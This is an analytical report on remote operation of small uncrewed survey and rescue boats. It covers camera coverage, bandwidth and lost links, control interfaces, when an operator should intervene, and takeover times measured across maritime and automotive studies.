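A camera with a 60-degree field of view shows 30 degrees on each side of the bow. Under the COLREGs, a crossing vessel that has right of way can approach from as far as 112.5 degrees to starboard, so most of that sector is off the screen. A wider lens covers the sector but puts fewer pixels on each object. A swimmer's head that covers 4 pixels at 100 metres with the 60-degree lens covers fewer than 2 with a 180-degree lens on the same camera.

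Compression removes more detail. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 images per second requires about 1,500 Mbps, while Smirnov and Tomforde tested high-resolution streams at 6 Mbps, 250 times less. Compression software saves data mainly by sending only the changes between images and by smoothing fine texture. This works poorly on water because the whole surface changes constantly, and smoothing can erase details such as a faint ripple over a submerged log. Smirnov and Tomforde also set their encoder to send complete images as rarely as possible, which saves bandwidth but means the picture can take longer to recover when data is lost.

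Upload capacity is the scarce resource, because the boat sends video to the shore. Smirnov and Tomforde allow 50 Mbps for six to eight good video streams and one lidar stream. In their simulations, other users' devices cut the available rate to 10–30 Mbps, and the round-trip time then rose to one or two seconds. The long round trips are simulated, but the team also often saw capacity fall and video freeze on real voyages. Denizer and colleagues tried to send 50 Mbps while moving and averaged 36 Mbps over Starlink and 41 and 49 Mbps over the 5G networks.

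An operator can work with less bandwidth. EE World's *cellular network connects autonomous sea vessel to land* describes a vessel that a crew in Boston supervised over two 4G modems at 6 to 20 Mbps, which was enough for its video. The geostationary link off Ireland uploaded only 1.68 Mbps, too little for even one of Kiel's 2 Mbps streams, but an operator on shore used it to turn an underwater robot in steps of 1 degree and change its depth in steps of 10 centimetres. This used about 0.03 Mbps towards the ship and 0.12 Mbps back, because the robot held its own position and the operator sent only new targets. A supervisor can therefore change a boat's waypoints over a link far too slow for steering by video.

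### Losing the link

Most satellite interruptions are short. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports 364 outages in 132 hours on one ship and 44 in 84 hours on another, most lasting about a second or less. Something blocking the sky caused 84 of the first ship's outages, mostly while it lay beside a bridge in Dubrovnik, where one interruption lasted about 6 seconds. Operators also steer by hand most often in harbours. A small boat would probably have a worse connection than a cruise ship, which is stable and has a clear view of the sky at sea.

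A frozen picture of calm water can look like live video, so an operator may not notice at once that the link has failed. A clock or a moving marker that stops with the video would make the failure obvious.

The vessel supervised from Boston had its two modems on different mobile networks, so that one could fail without cutting off the crew. Both networks reached only about 11 kilometres from shore, so the second modem was no help beyond that distance. One of Bokern's five trials ended when the connection failed completely. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, calls total loss of the data link a critical concern for remotely operated inland ships. It advises keeping a competent operator in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as holding a safe position by itself.

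### Ship sense

Mariners call an experienced person's feel for a vessel "ship sense". Someone on deck can be looking at something else and still notice from the roll that the waves have moved round to the side, from the engine's note that something has fouled the propeller, and from the wind on their face that the boat is about to drift towards the quay.

Sensors can measure much of this. An inertial unit records roll, an anemometer measures wind, and a rise in motor current may indicate weed on the propeller. On the algae survey, a sudden loss of speed could alert the operator to an obstacle under the surface. But these readings help only if the operator looks at them and knows what they mean. Peng and colleagues add that onboard sensors usually filter out engine sound and turbulence as noise, although operators on the bank use both.

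A ship can send some of the sound ashore. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) describes an experiment in which a ship streams sound from inside and outside the bridge, along with video, radar and chart data, to a captain who monitors four vessels. The researchers record the captain's gaze and heart response.

Operators ashore also feel no personal danger. One of Peng and colleagues' interviewees, S-Chen, said that beginners believe their mistakes have no real consequences. They change waypoints while the boat is still moving, even after instructors have told them to stop it first.

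### Watching from the bank

An operator on the bank can see the currents, hear a ship's horn and judge depth by eye, and his short-range controller responds quickly. A control room lacks these advantages, so the engineers in the study often prefer to dock from the bank.

One engineer estimated the useful visual range in open surroundings at roughly 1,000 to 1,500 metres, and another said it was longer on a large lake. A third said that on rivers more than 200 metres wide, operators struggle to tell the bow from the stern and so prefer automatic control. These are personal estimates, but the difference between them makes sense. At 1,000 metres, a boat 1.5 metres long spans about 5 arcminutes, and a good eye can resolve detail of about 1 arcminute, so the operator can see the boat but not which way it points. At 200 metres, it spans 26 arcminutes, slightly less than the width of the full moon,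 and its shape is only just clear. Glare, darkness and reeds shorten both distances.

Steering becomes confusing when the boat heads back toward the operator, because its right is then the operator's left. Pushing the stick to the right makes the boat move left in the operator's view. In the post-construction survey, the boat crossed the channel back and forth on lines 5 metres apart, so the operator had to make this reversal on every other line. An error of more than 1 metre could spoil the data.

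Peng and colleagues suggest reversing the stick automatically whenever the boat approaches the operator, but they have not tested this. It could cause new mistakes, because the software would have to switch at some angle, perhaps in the middle of a turn. While the stick was reversed, an operator who glanced at the view from the boat's camera would find the controls backwards. An arrow on the map showing the boat's heading is safer, though the operator has to look away from the boat to read it.

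### Joysticks and on-screen dials

Seven of the nine interviewees disliked the on-screen dials and complained mainly that they do not reset. A sprung joystick returns to the centre when the operator lets go, but a dial has to be set back by hand while the operator watches delayed video. S-Zhu, a solution architect, said that manual steering often leaves him little attention for the surroundings.

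Beyond the range of the handheld controller, operators may have only the dials, which work over the internet at any distance. They may therefore have to use the least popular control when the delay is longest and the view is poorest. A sprung joystick connected through the same internet link would avoid this.

The early boats of all five organisations used two joysticks, one for speed and one for direction, and users mixed them up. Two of the organisations have since changed to a single joystick that the operator pushes for speed and twists to steer.

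### Tests of better displays

Designers often propose showing the operator where the vehicle will be once the delayed command takes effect. Fahlén and colleagues tested this idea in a crane display, where a pale "ghost" of the lifting frame moved as soon as the user pressed a key. A third display had arrows that lit up when the crane carried out each command. The table gives the average time to stack ten containers.

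| Delay | Plain display | Ghost | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 315 s | 319 s | 320 s |
| 500 ms | 425 s | 446 s | 423 s |
| 800 ms | 495 s | 496 s | 515 s |

Neither aid made a significant difference. The analysis treated the three displays as if different people had used each one, although all 20 participants used all three, which makes a small benefit harder to detect. Still, the average results were hardly better with the aids. A predicted path might help more on a boat, which keeps drifting while the operator waits, but it would also be less accurate, because wind and current would push the boat off the predicted path.

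There is better evidence that decision-support systems help operators. In the experiment reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 32 people, including gamers and navigators, dealt with critical events on simulated vessels and performed worse without such a system.

Showing operators more of the scene does not reliably help. S-Chen said that beginners given a 180-degree view mostly watch less than 100 degrees of it, and that they "drown in multiple windows". Another interviewee, S-Sun, found that operators' perception and decisions did not improve in proportion to the number of screens added, and his team now plans to combine the screens into a single three-dimensional view. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, also warn that the volume of sensor data could increase the workload in control centres,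 even though automation is supposed to reduce it. Peng and colleagues did not measure workload, so we cannot tell from the interviews how many views are too many.

Researchers at the Norwegian university NTNU built a more immersive workstation called Prometheus. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, it went through seven versions, from a single screen in a van to a cockpit that surrounds the operator, with operator feedback, usability tests and body measurements along the way. These methods are good for finding design faults, but showing that the cockpit leads to safer steering than a plain screen would require a trial comparing the two.

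Augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the operator's view, could mark a safe corridor on the water or outline an obstacle that only the boat's camera can see. Peng and colleagues recommend it, but the evidence in their study is thin, since it comes from two engineers who gave it 3 out of 5 as a training aid. They also recommend clearly displaying whether the boat is under manual or automatic control and locking the irrelevant controls in each mode. They did not test this either, but it is inexpensive and addresses the mistake beginners make when they edit a route while the boat is still following it.

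## The decisions an operator makes during a mission

A remote operator has to make decisions using delayed and incomplete information, and software takes over only some of those decisions. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) argues that decision support redistributes tasks, authority and responsibility between people and automation rather than replacing people. In the three missions that Peng and colleagues observed, much was still left to the operator of a small boat.

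| Mission | Water | How the operator ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Algal bloom detection | Rivers or lakes where floods have moved the shoreline | Drove the boundary by hand, then let the software follow a spiral |
| Concealed pipe inspection | A channel 5 km long, about 10 m wide and 1.5–2 m deep | Steered by hand 2 m from each bank while reading sonar images |
| Post-construction survey | A narrow channel beside new structures such as bridges or dams | Steered by hand across the channel on lines 5 m apart |

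### Whether to launch

Before launch, the operator can check the weather forecast, the batteries, the radio link and the motors. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* (2024), a guidance note on training remote operators, lists pre-departure checks of the vessel and the control centre. Under this guidance, operators should also include forecasts of radio coverage in the voyage plan.

The state of the water is harder to check. Wind can suddenly pile up algae. The pipe inspection channel had shallows less than a metre deep, and algae covered more than a fifth of its surface. An operator may not discover algae or shallows until the boat is already in them.

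An operator can usually postpone a survey without losing much time. In *Evaluation of Unmanned Surface Vessel (USV) Technology for Bathymetric Surveying*, Wolek and Nikonowicz (2025) describe launching the HyDrone, a small survey boat, 25 times at ten sites for North Carolina's transport department. Setting up and packing up each took less than 30 minutes on average, so a cancelled launch wastes about an hour plus the drive. A defective motor caused one of the longer delays. The same fault in midstream could leave the boat drifting until someone fetched it. A rescue service has less reason to wait, because a swimmer could die if the launch is delayed.

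### Where to draw the safe area

On the algae mission, the operator drove the boat around the boundary, using stains on the plants, sediment plumes and the boat's collision alerts to judge where the water's edge was. The software then planned a route inside the recorded boundary.

When the boundary is recorded with the boat's own receiver, the clearance has to allow for little chart error. It must still allow for errors in position and steering, and for possible changes in the water level after the drive. The operator can also mistake a floating mat for the bank. The boat may run aground if he draws the boundary too wide, and the survey misses the bays where algae collect if he draws it too tight.

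Drawing the area on a screen is quicker but takes practice. One engineer, E-Huang, gave the example of a map on which 2 cm represents 20 metres. At that scale, a 2 mm slip uses up a 2-metre safety margin. He tests beginners by asking them to plot a straight route as close to the shore as they safely can, usually 2 metres away.

Software can help choose the margin. Wolek and Nikonowicz designed a planner that combines earlier depth measurements with statistics on how accurately the boat follows a path. It adjusts the route until the estimated risk of collision falls below a chosen limit, while covering as much of the area as possible.

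One unmanned boat generally stayed within 0.3 metres of its planned line on straight sections but strayed by about a metre at turns. Its software treated a waypoint as reached once the boat was within 2 metres of it. A 2-metre margin may therefore be enough along a straight bank but too small at a corner, so an operator should place the turns further from the bank.

### Which mode to use

E-Huang prefers manual control on rivers less than 15 metres wide. He finds it quicker to steer by eye than to place waypoints accurately on a flat map, and the throttle and rudder respond faster than the software's corrections. The pipe inspection channel was well under 15 metres wide.

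Manual control takes time and attention, however. At half a metre per second, one pass along both banks of a 5 km stretch takes more than 5.5 hours. The operator also had to make more than three extra passes over each suspected pipe. He had to watch the boat, the bank and the sonar images while keeping his footing on a 20-degree slope. If his attention lapsed, he could steer the boat into the bank or miss a pipe. Having a second person watch the sonar images would be a simple improvement.

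On the post-construction survey, the team chose manual control because the maps were inaccurate and lacked detail. Poor maps are a good reason to keep a person watching the banks but a weaker reason to steer every line by hand, because the HyDrone's software kept well within the survey's 1-metre tolerance on straight sections in open water.

Choosing between automatic and manual control is harder near bridges, which can block satellite signals. Under one bridge, Wolek and Nikonowicz recorded horizontal position errors that were mostly around 0.7 metres but sometimes reached 10 metres. At two other bridges, the position stayed accurate. An operator could reasonably use automatic mode in open stretches and steer manually near structures that block the signals. Manual steering would keep the boat off the piers, but it would not correct the positions recorded with the depth measurements.

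The choice between manual and automatic steering also depends on the purpose of the mission. U-Wu, a researcher who samples algal blooms, steers by hand because he follows the water-quality readings towards the worst patches and cannot plan that route in advance. For mapping, automatic mode is usually better because people find it hard to steer a straight line by eye.

On precise coastal surveys, a crewed mothership follows S-Chen's USVs, supplying satellite corrections and making up for their short battery life. Its crew also correct deviations at once, whereas the software takes several seconds to replan. S-Chen said that his surveys allow less than 5 cm of sideways error. Peng and colleagues attribute this limit to the international survey standard S-44, but S-44 limits the error in recorded positions rather than how far a vessel strays from its line, and its horizontal limits are a metre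 or more. The cost of the crewed boat is therefore easier to justify when a client actually needs the vessels to stay within 5 cm of their lines. S-Chen said that running the vessels in parallel still cuts total costs by 20%, but the paper does not show the calculation.

### When to change the route

When a maritime authority suddenly closes a channel, the operator has to redirect the boat immediately, according to S-Sun, whose company works near the coast. The order specifies where the boat may not go, but not always how long the closure will last. If the operator misses the order, the boat may break the law or enter an area where divers are working, whereas an unnecessary detour wastes some time and battery power.

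The standard procedure for changing a route is to stop the boat, leave automatic mode, edit the waypoints and check them before restarting. Software can accept a new waypoint instantly, but the rudder and propulsion take time to respond. At speed, a sudden change can therefore send the boat well off course.

A stopped boat drifts and may block another vessel, so near a bank or in traffic, the operator should steer into clear water before editing the route.

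### Whether a warning calls for intervention

Suppose an alarm sounds, or the boat slows or swerves for no obvious reason. Let p be the probability of a collision if the operator does nothing, L the loss from that collision, and C the cost of intervening. Doing nothing costs pL on average. If intervention always prevents the collision, it costs C. The operator should therefore intervene when

p > C/L

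Suppose, for illustration, that an interruption costs $500 in lost time and repeated work, and a collision would destroy a vessel worth $186,000. The operator should step in when the risk of collision is above 500/186,000, or about 0.3%. At a risk of 1%, doing nothing costs $1,860 on average, which is more than the interruption costs. At 0.1% it costs $186, so the operator should leave the software alone.

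The risk that justifies acting is lower than many people would guess, and lower still for cheaper actions. If slowing down for a minute costs $20, it is worthwhile at a risk of about 0.01%. An unsure operator should therefore often slow the boat first and take over only if the danger persists.

To estimate p, the operator needs to know how the boat normally behaves. The HyDrone overshoots its turns and then weaves briefly across the line. An operator who knows this will ignore weaving after a turn but investigate it on a straight section.

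The display also affects the operator's decision. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a simulator test that compared radar alone with radar plus a narrow camera view. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply.

### Limits of the simple rule

The example's largest omission is injury. If a collision could kill a kayaker and we value that loss at $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. No operator can judge such a small probability by looking at a screen, so near swimmers and kayaks a fixed rule, such as slowing down whenever a person is within a set distance, is more practical than a calculation. A gentle bump against a quay might cost almost nothing, so operators accept bumps when docking.

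Operators have a poor idea of how likely a collision is, even when only the boat is at risk. An operator would need to have ignored about 1,100 similar warnings without a collision to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below the threshold in the example. Few operators will have seen that many comparable cases, and the next warning may come in different weather.

Intervention can also fail or cause a collision itself. If q is the probability of a collision after the operator intervenes, the rule becomes

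p − q > C/L

If intervention only halves the risk, the threshold in the example doubles to about 0.5%. If intervention removes the original risk but steering through delayed video adds a 1% risk of its own, the operator should take over only when the original risk exceeds about 1.3%.

The *Review* cites a hazard analysis that found about 51% more scenarios that could lead to unsafe decisions under direct remote control than under supervision. The analysis counted possible scenarios, so the figure does not show how often operators make these errors.

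Finally, the rule treats the decision as a single choice, but an operator can often wait and learn more. Waiting is useful only while there is still enough time to act.

### Over-trust and under-trust

An operator who trusts the software too much will leave it alone when it needs help, which is a miss. One who trusts it too little will take over when it does not need help, which is a false alarm. Taking over when the software needs help is a hit, and leaving it alone when it does not is a correct rejection. The *Review* uses the same four categories but also counts accepting a bad plan from the software as a false alarm, whereas this report counts it as a miss.

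Suppose that ten out of 1,000 warnings would be followed by a collision if the operator did nothing. The comparison of four operators below uses the costs from the earlier example and assumes that intervention always works.

| Operator | Takeovers | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes over | 0 | 0 | 10 | $1,860,000 |
| Trusting | 50 | 41 | 1 | $211,000 |
| Wary | 300 | 290 | 0 | $150,000 |
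| Always takes over | 1,000 | 990 | 0 | $500,000 |

The wary operator makes 300 takeovers, 290 of them unnecessary, and still does best because one miss costs as much as 372 false alarms. A company that judged operators by how rarely they interrupted the software would reward the wrong ones. However, taking over every time is expensive, and would be worse if each takeover added risk.

These categories also leave out timing. The *Review* lists taking over at the wrong time as a separate error, since an operator can spot a danger and still act too late.

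Operators have well-calibrated trust when they rely on the software as much as it deserves. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that, in research on automation, trust counts as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers typically test this by varying a system's trustworthiness and measuring whether people's reliance rises and falls with it. Counting how often an operator accepts the software's decisions is a poor substitute, because an operator who has stopped watching a reliable boat will have an excellent record until the boat fails.

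Alarm settings also affect trust. Peng and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a vibration and a loud alarm when the pipe inspection boat comes within 1.5 metres of the shore. Since the boat should stay 2 metres away, this leaves half a metre for normal variation. If the software steered as accurately as the HyDrone's, the alarm would seldom sound on straight sections but might sound often at bends, and operators could learn to ignore it.

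### Whether to radio another vessel

According to S-Chen, a cargo vessel's watchkeeper fell asleep near the mouth of the Yangtze in 2023, and the vessel was at risk of colliding with a USV. The USV's operator called on VHF, the short-range voice radio that ships use, and woke him in time. Peng and colleagues conclude that direct communication is better than predictive algorithms.

One reported success cannot support such a broad conclusion. The paper does not report how far apart the vessels were or whether the USV could have turned away. An interviewee is also more likely to remember a call that worked than one that nobody answered.

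Radio calls can make matters worse. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022) describes two ships approaching each other in fog. An officer on one ship called to arrange a port-to-port pass but had meant to say starboard to starboard, and the ships collided. In another case, an officer agreed on a manoeuvre with the wrong ship. The agency warns that crews can also waste time trying to make contact when they should be following the COLREGs.

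The Yangtze call was different because the operator was trying to get someone's attention and did not need to negotiate who would pass on which side. A short call is reasonable when another vessel seems unaware of the USV, especially if AIS supplies the other vessel's name. But the operator should not delay a manoeuvre to wait for a reply. In the earlier example of two boats crossing at 10 knots, the boats would get about 440 metres closer during a minute on the radio.

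### When to abort or return

In its training syllabus, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency asks operators to put abort points in the voyage plan. These are places where the operator decides whether to continue while the boat can still turn back, such as just before a channel too narrow to turn around in. Setting them in advance helps because the pressure to finish grows during the mission. S-Zhong, a solution architect, said many clients pay more attention to the results than to the state of the boat.

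Battery charge is easier to measure than most risks, but an average across batteries can hide one that is draining faster than the others. On the HyDrone, the port battery drained almost twice as fast as the starboard one and limited a survey to about three hours. At the speed of the pipe inspection, a boat that could run for only that long could cover one bank but not both.

Current also changes when the boat must turn back. If it travels at speed v through the water and first goes downstream with a current of speed c, the longest it can travel outwards is

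t = T(v − c)/(2v)

where T is the total time available. With v = 1.5 metres per second, c = 0.5 and T = 3 hours, the boat must turn back after one hour, because the return takes two. Keeping half an hour in reserve brings the turning point forward to 50 minutes. This assumes that the batteries drain at a steady rate.

Operators decide when to end a mission, since returning too early leaves the survey unfinished and perhaps adds another day's work, while waiting too long can leave the boat without power in a current. When the charge is low or equipment fails, they choose the shortest or safest way back. These may differ if the shortest route runs against a strong current.

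Problems on shore can also be a reason to abort. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) has checklists for a fire in the control room and for an operator who falls ill. Both include checking for nearby traffic and preparing to pass control to a backup centre.

### What beginners get wrong

S-Chen's company does not let beginners set waypoints on their first attempt. Beginners often add extra waypoints by accident, and the boat leaves its intended route. Many notice only when the journey takes longer than expected. They may then edit the route without stopping the boat, because they think mistakes have no consequences.

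Locking the route while the boat moves in automatic mode would prevent some of these errors, but the software would need an exception for emergencies.

Beginners also tend to watch the waypoints and neglect landmarks around the boat. This makes a wrong chart or false position harder to notice, because the boat can appear on its planned route on the screen while heading for the bank.

Instructors often compare a USV to a flying drone, and one user said that operating it sometimes felt like playing Mario Kart. These comparisons help people learn the controls quickly and give them confidence, but can mislead them about stopping, because a USV drifts when it stops.

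### Training and qualifications

The company where engineers E-Zhang and E-Sheng work requires new operators to complete both manual and automatic missions under supervision before working alone. The two engineers said, "Manuals explain 'how,' but only practice teaches 'when'." Peng and colleagues did not test whether operators trained this way make fewer mistakes.

Under Britain's MGN 703, remote operators of vessels certified to the Workboat Code need the same certificates as people who run crewed vessels. Before standing watch, they must also train in remote operations, radio, cyber security and the particular vessel and control centre. The suggested syllabus covers the effects of delay, when to intervene in automated navigation, and how to put a vessel into a safe state and recover it.

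In June 2025 the agency published a pilot scheme with a more detailed path:

1. A candidate who already holds a suitable seagoing certificate takes a course of at least 40 hours.
2. The candidate then stands watch in a remote operations centre for at least 120 hours over at least 15 days.
3. A second course of at least 40 hours qualifies the candidate for a management role, with further training every five years.

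The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *RO Certification Framework* accepts certificates for workboats, merchant ships or larger fishing vessels. Experience at sea should help operators recognise a dangerous crossing, but it does not prepare them for a frozen video picture. The scheme therefore requires that any simulator used in the courses can reproduce poor connections and equipment failures. This matters because an operator could complete 120 uneventful hours without having to make an urgent decision.

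The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote operator training and certification pilot framework* describes the scheme as an initial benchmark to test and revise, and MGN 703 continues to apply in the meantime. The new international MASS Code leaves much about operator training and certification undecided. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* reports that, for now, existing standards for seafarers may be considered for jobs in remote operations centres.

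The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1* notes that eligible unmanned vessels under 2.5 metres long can operate in Britain without a certificate from the agency. Many river survey boats are small enough to qualify, so how well their operators are trained depends largely on the companies and universities that run the boats.

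## Taking control in time and supervising several vessels

An operator must intervene early enough that the boat still has room to manoeuvre when the command takes effect. Average takeover times range from under 3 seconds for drivers of automated cars to about 3 minutes for ships' masters called to the bridge. The time also depends on how closely the operator was following the boat and whether another boat needed help at the same moment.

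### The steps of a takeover

Takeover time runs from an alert until the operator has effective control of the vessel. It has five parts:

1. The operator notices the alert.
2. The operator works out which vessel it concerns, what is around it and where everything is heading.
3. The operator chooses an action.
4. The command travels to the vessel, which adds about half a second on a good link and more on a congested one.
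5. The motors or rudder respond and the vessel begins to change course or speed.

Someone who has been following the boat can skip most of the second step. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes a backup operator, who follows the navigational information and decides whether to take over, from a passive operator, who waits until the system requests help. The passive operator therefore starts with little idea of what is happening. The review also found that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

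The shipping magazine Hansa (2021) describes a disagreement over whether operators should be able to take over in "six seconds or six minutes". Engineers want a short handover so that a person can solve problems the software cannot. Human factors specialists point out that the person first needs time to understand the situation.

### A time budget for a head-on meeting

Suppose a USV travelling at 6 knots meets a motorboat coming straight towards it at 25 knots. They approach each other at 31 knots, or 15.9 metres per second. If the USV detects the motorboat at distance D, they meet after

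t = D/(v₁ + v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds. At 500 metres, t is about 31 seconds, so a 20-second takeover leaves 11 seconds for the manoeuvre. At 1,500 metres, t is about 94 seconds and the same takeover leaves 74.

The table shows how far apart the boats pass if the operator then turns the USV 90 degrees to starboard. The distances are for a USV that turns at 10 degrees per second from the moment the operator has control, and a motorboat that holds its course and speed.

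| Takeover time | Passing distance if detected at 500 m | Passing distance if detected at 1,500 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 67 m | 310 m |
| 20 s | 29 m | 270 m |
| 30 s | Less than 1 m | 230 m |
| 60 s | Too late | 120 m |
| 3 minutes | Too late | Too late |

With detection at 500 metres, ten extra seconds turn a close pass into a collision. With detection at 1,500 metres, they make little difference.

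The time budget runs from detecting a hazard to the last moment when action can still avoid it, so it is shorter than the time until the boats meet. To pass 50 metres clear, the USV must start turning while the boats are still about 270 metres apart, 17 seconds before they would meet. Detection at 500 metres therefore leaves just under 15 seconds, which is too short for a 20-second takeover, while detection at 1,500 metres leaves 77 seconds, which is enough.

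A small motorboat is hard to detect at 1,500 metres. On the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples, a boat 2 metres wide seen from ahead is about 7 pixels across at 500 metres and 2 at 1,500 metres. Lidar usually reaches only 200 metres, and at that distance the USV cannot pass 50 metres clear even if it turns at once. The USV therefore needs radar, a camera with a narrower view, or an AIS signal from the motorboat. If the USV stopped as soon as it detected the motorboat, the 31 seconds would increase only to 39, because most of the closing speed comes from the motorboat.

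### Ships' masters called to the bridge

A conventional ship has a similar handover when the officer on watch calls the master, who may be asleep or doing paperwork. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) treated the ship as an autonomous system from the master's point of view, since it runs without him until someone calls. They surveyed 47 master mariners online, 38 of whom had received emergency calls, an average of about 11 each over their careers.

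The masters estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, with maximums of 10 and 30 minutes, respectively. The estimates had almost no correlation with experience (−0.007).

The researchers also asked about two particular calls.

| Call | Average time to take control | Average time budget |
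|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

On average, even the most stressful calls left about 5 minutes to act. But a master who needed 10 minutes would have used nearly all of the average time available in the most recent emergencies and exceeded the average for the most stressful ones. Nine of the 47 said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency, and eight of those nine had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in 5 minutes.

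Collision avoidance was the most common reason for the most stressful calls to masters. Masters have handled many such encounters, so Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the stress may have come from officers calling too late. A similar delay can occur on an automated vessel if its software works on an encounter for too long before alerting the operator.

The masters also found people more helpful than alarms. In the most stressful situations, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as fully effective, but only 18 rated the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment that highly, and 11 called the alarms ineffective. An officer can explain, for example, that the ship to port has not answered the radio and seems to be turning. A USV operator has nobody aboard to ask, so the alert itself should identify the hazard, show where it is and give the time left to act.

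Only 37 people answered every question in the survey. The answers rely on memory, so the masters may have remembered themselves as quicker or calmer than they were. The paper says at one point that the times do not account for the walk to the bridge, but the masters were asked how long they needed to reach it, so their answers probably include the walk. An operator already seated at a console should therefore be faster.

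### Operators already at the controls

In 2024, Shyshova and colleagues published first experimental results on takeovers of highly automated inland vessels. According to Christensen and colleagues, the results suggest that a takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. It would probably take longer in real traffic, where the operator may have to identify several vessels and answer a radio. In *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels*, Hornig, Moser and colleagues based their design on the same results but allowed 40 seconds for the person to get to the controls, assess the situation and plan.

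The experiment in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* that showed the benefit of decision support also tested other influences on an operator's performance. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people supervise simulated vessels and varied five things:

- whether the participant was a gamer or a navigator
- whether the participant monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes beforehand
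- whether the participant supervised one vessel or three
- whether the critical event allowed 20 or 60 seconds to act
- whether a decision-support system was available

Each participant dealt with two events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over without being asked.

Participants performed worse without decision support, when supervising three vessels, and when they had only 20 seconds to act. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. Seagoing experience may still matter, because a short simulated emergency tests quick reactions more than the ability to recognise a dangerous situation early.

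Five factors with two options each give 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If each combination had one person, the researchers could compare 16 people on each side of every factor. This design is reasonable for detecting the effect of each factor alone, but much weaker at showing whether two difficulties make each other worse, for example whether three vessels are manageable with 60 seconds but not with 20. Because the handover always came first, practice or tiredness could explain any difference between the two kinds of event.

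### Why the figures differ

Research on cars has found much shorter takeover times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, found that average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been doing a demanding task.

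| Evidence | Where the person starts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Car studies | In the driver's seat | 2.7 s on average |
| Shyshova and colleagues | At the controls of an automated inland vessel | More than 20 s |
| Hornig and colleagues | Away from the controls | 40 s, a design assumption |
| Veitch and colleagues | Supervising simulated vessels | 20 or 60 s, set by the researchers |
| Wróbel and colleagues | Anywhere on the ship | About 3 minutes, from memory |

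These figures measure different things. Veitch and colleagues allowed participants 20 or 60 seconds, which is not the time they took. A driver may count as having taken over once his hands are on the wheel, even if he does not yet understand the traffic. The masters' figure runs until they felt ready to make decisions, so it includes the time they needed to understand the situation. Wróbel and colleagues note that estimates of around 20 seconds assume the person is already in the control room.

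The time an operator needs to take control of a small USV depends on how they work. Someone on the bank who is already watching the boat, controller in hand, may need only a few seconds. Someone in a remote operations centre who is looking at another boat will probably need 20 seconds or more, and someone who has left their desk may need minutes. A company should therefore time takeovers with its own operators and displays, and plan for the slow ones, because an alarm timed for the average takeover comes too late for slower operators.

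Comparing such tests between companies will be difficult for now. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) treats robust test methods and standardised procedures as still to be developed. Researchers who want to repeat one of these studies must also decide what counts as an alert, when the takeover ends and how realistic the traffic should be, so two careful teams could easily get different results.

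### Timing the alarm to suit the operator

Many alarms sound when an obstacle comes within a fixed distance. Hornig and colleagues instead start from the time a person needs. Their system watches over a 105-metre inland vessel whose autopilot follows a planned track but ignores obstacles. It adds three times together:

T_safety = T_prep + T_s + T_buffer = 40 + 5 + 5 = 50 seconds

T_prep is the person's preparation time, T_s is the interval between the system's updates, and T_buffer allows time for the calculation. At 2.5 metres per second, the vessel travels 125 metres in 50 seconds, more than its length.

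The system predicts where the vessel will be after those 50 seconds if nobody intervenes, then looks for a safe path from there. If the best path stays on the planned track with plenty of room, the display is green. If the vessel would have to swerve or would pass fairly close to something, the display turns yellow and the shipmaster should get ready to take over. If every path would bring an obstacle or the edge of the channel inside a protected area twice the vessel's length and width, the display turns red and the shipmaster should take over at once.

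In simulations based on a stretch of the Rhine, the system gave warnings in a head-on meeting, in an overtaking manoeuvre with oncoming traffic, and when something blocked the whole channel. No people took part, so the simulations did not show whether 40 seconds is enough. The system assumed that its sensors had found every obstacle. A red warning comes when the vessel can no longer keep its full safety margin by steering alone, although the shipmaster may still be able to brake. Shipmasters should therefore use the yellow warning to prepare instead of waiting for red.

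The same approach would suit the USV in the head-on example. If the takeover takes 20 seconds and the turn takes 17, the alarm must sound when the boats are at least 590 metres apart. A 60-second takeover requires about 1,220 metres, and a 3-minute one about 3.1 kilometres. If the USV's sensors cannot detect the other vessel at the required distance, the operator must already be watching, or the USV must be able to avoid the vessel by itself.

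### Long, uneventful watches

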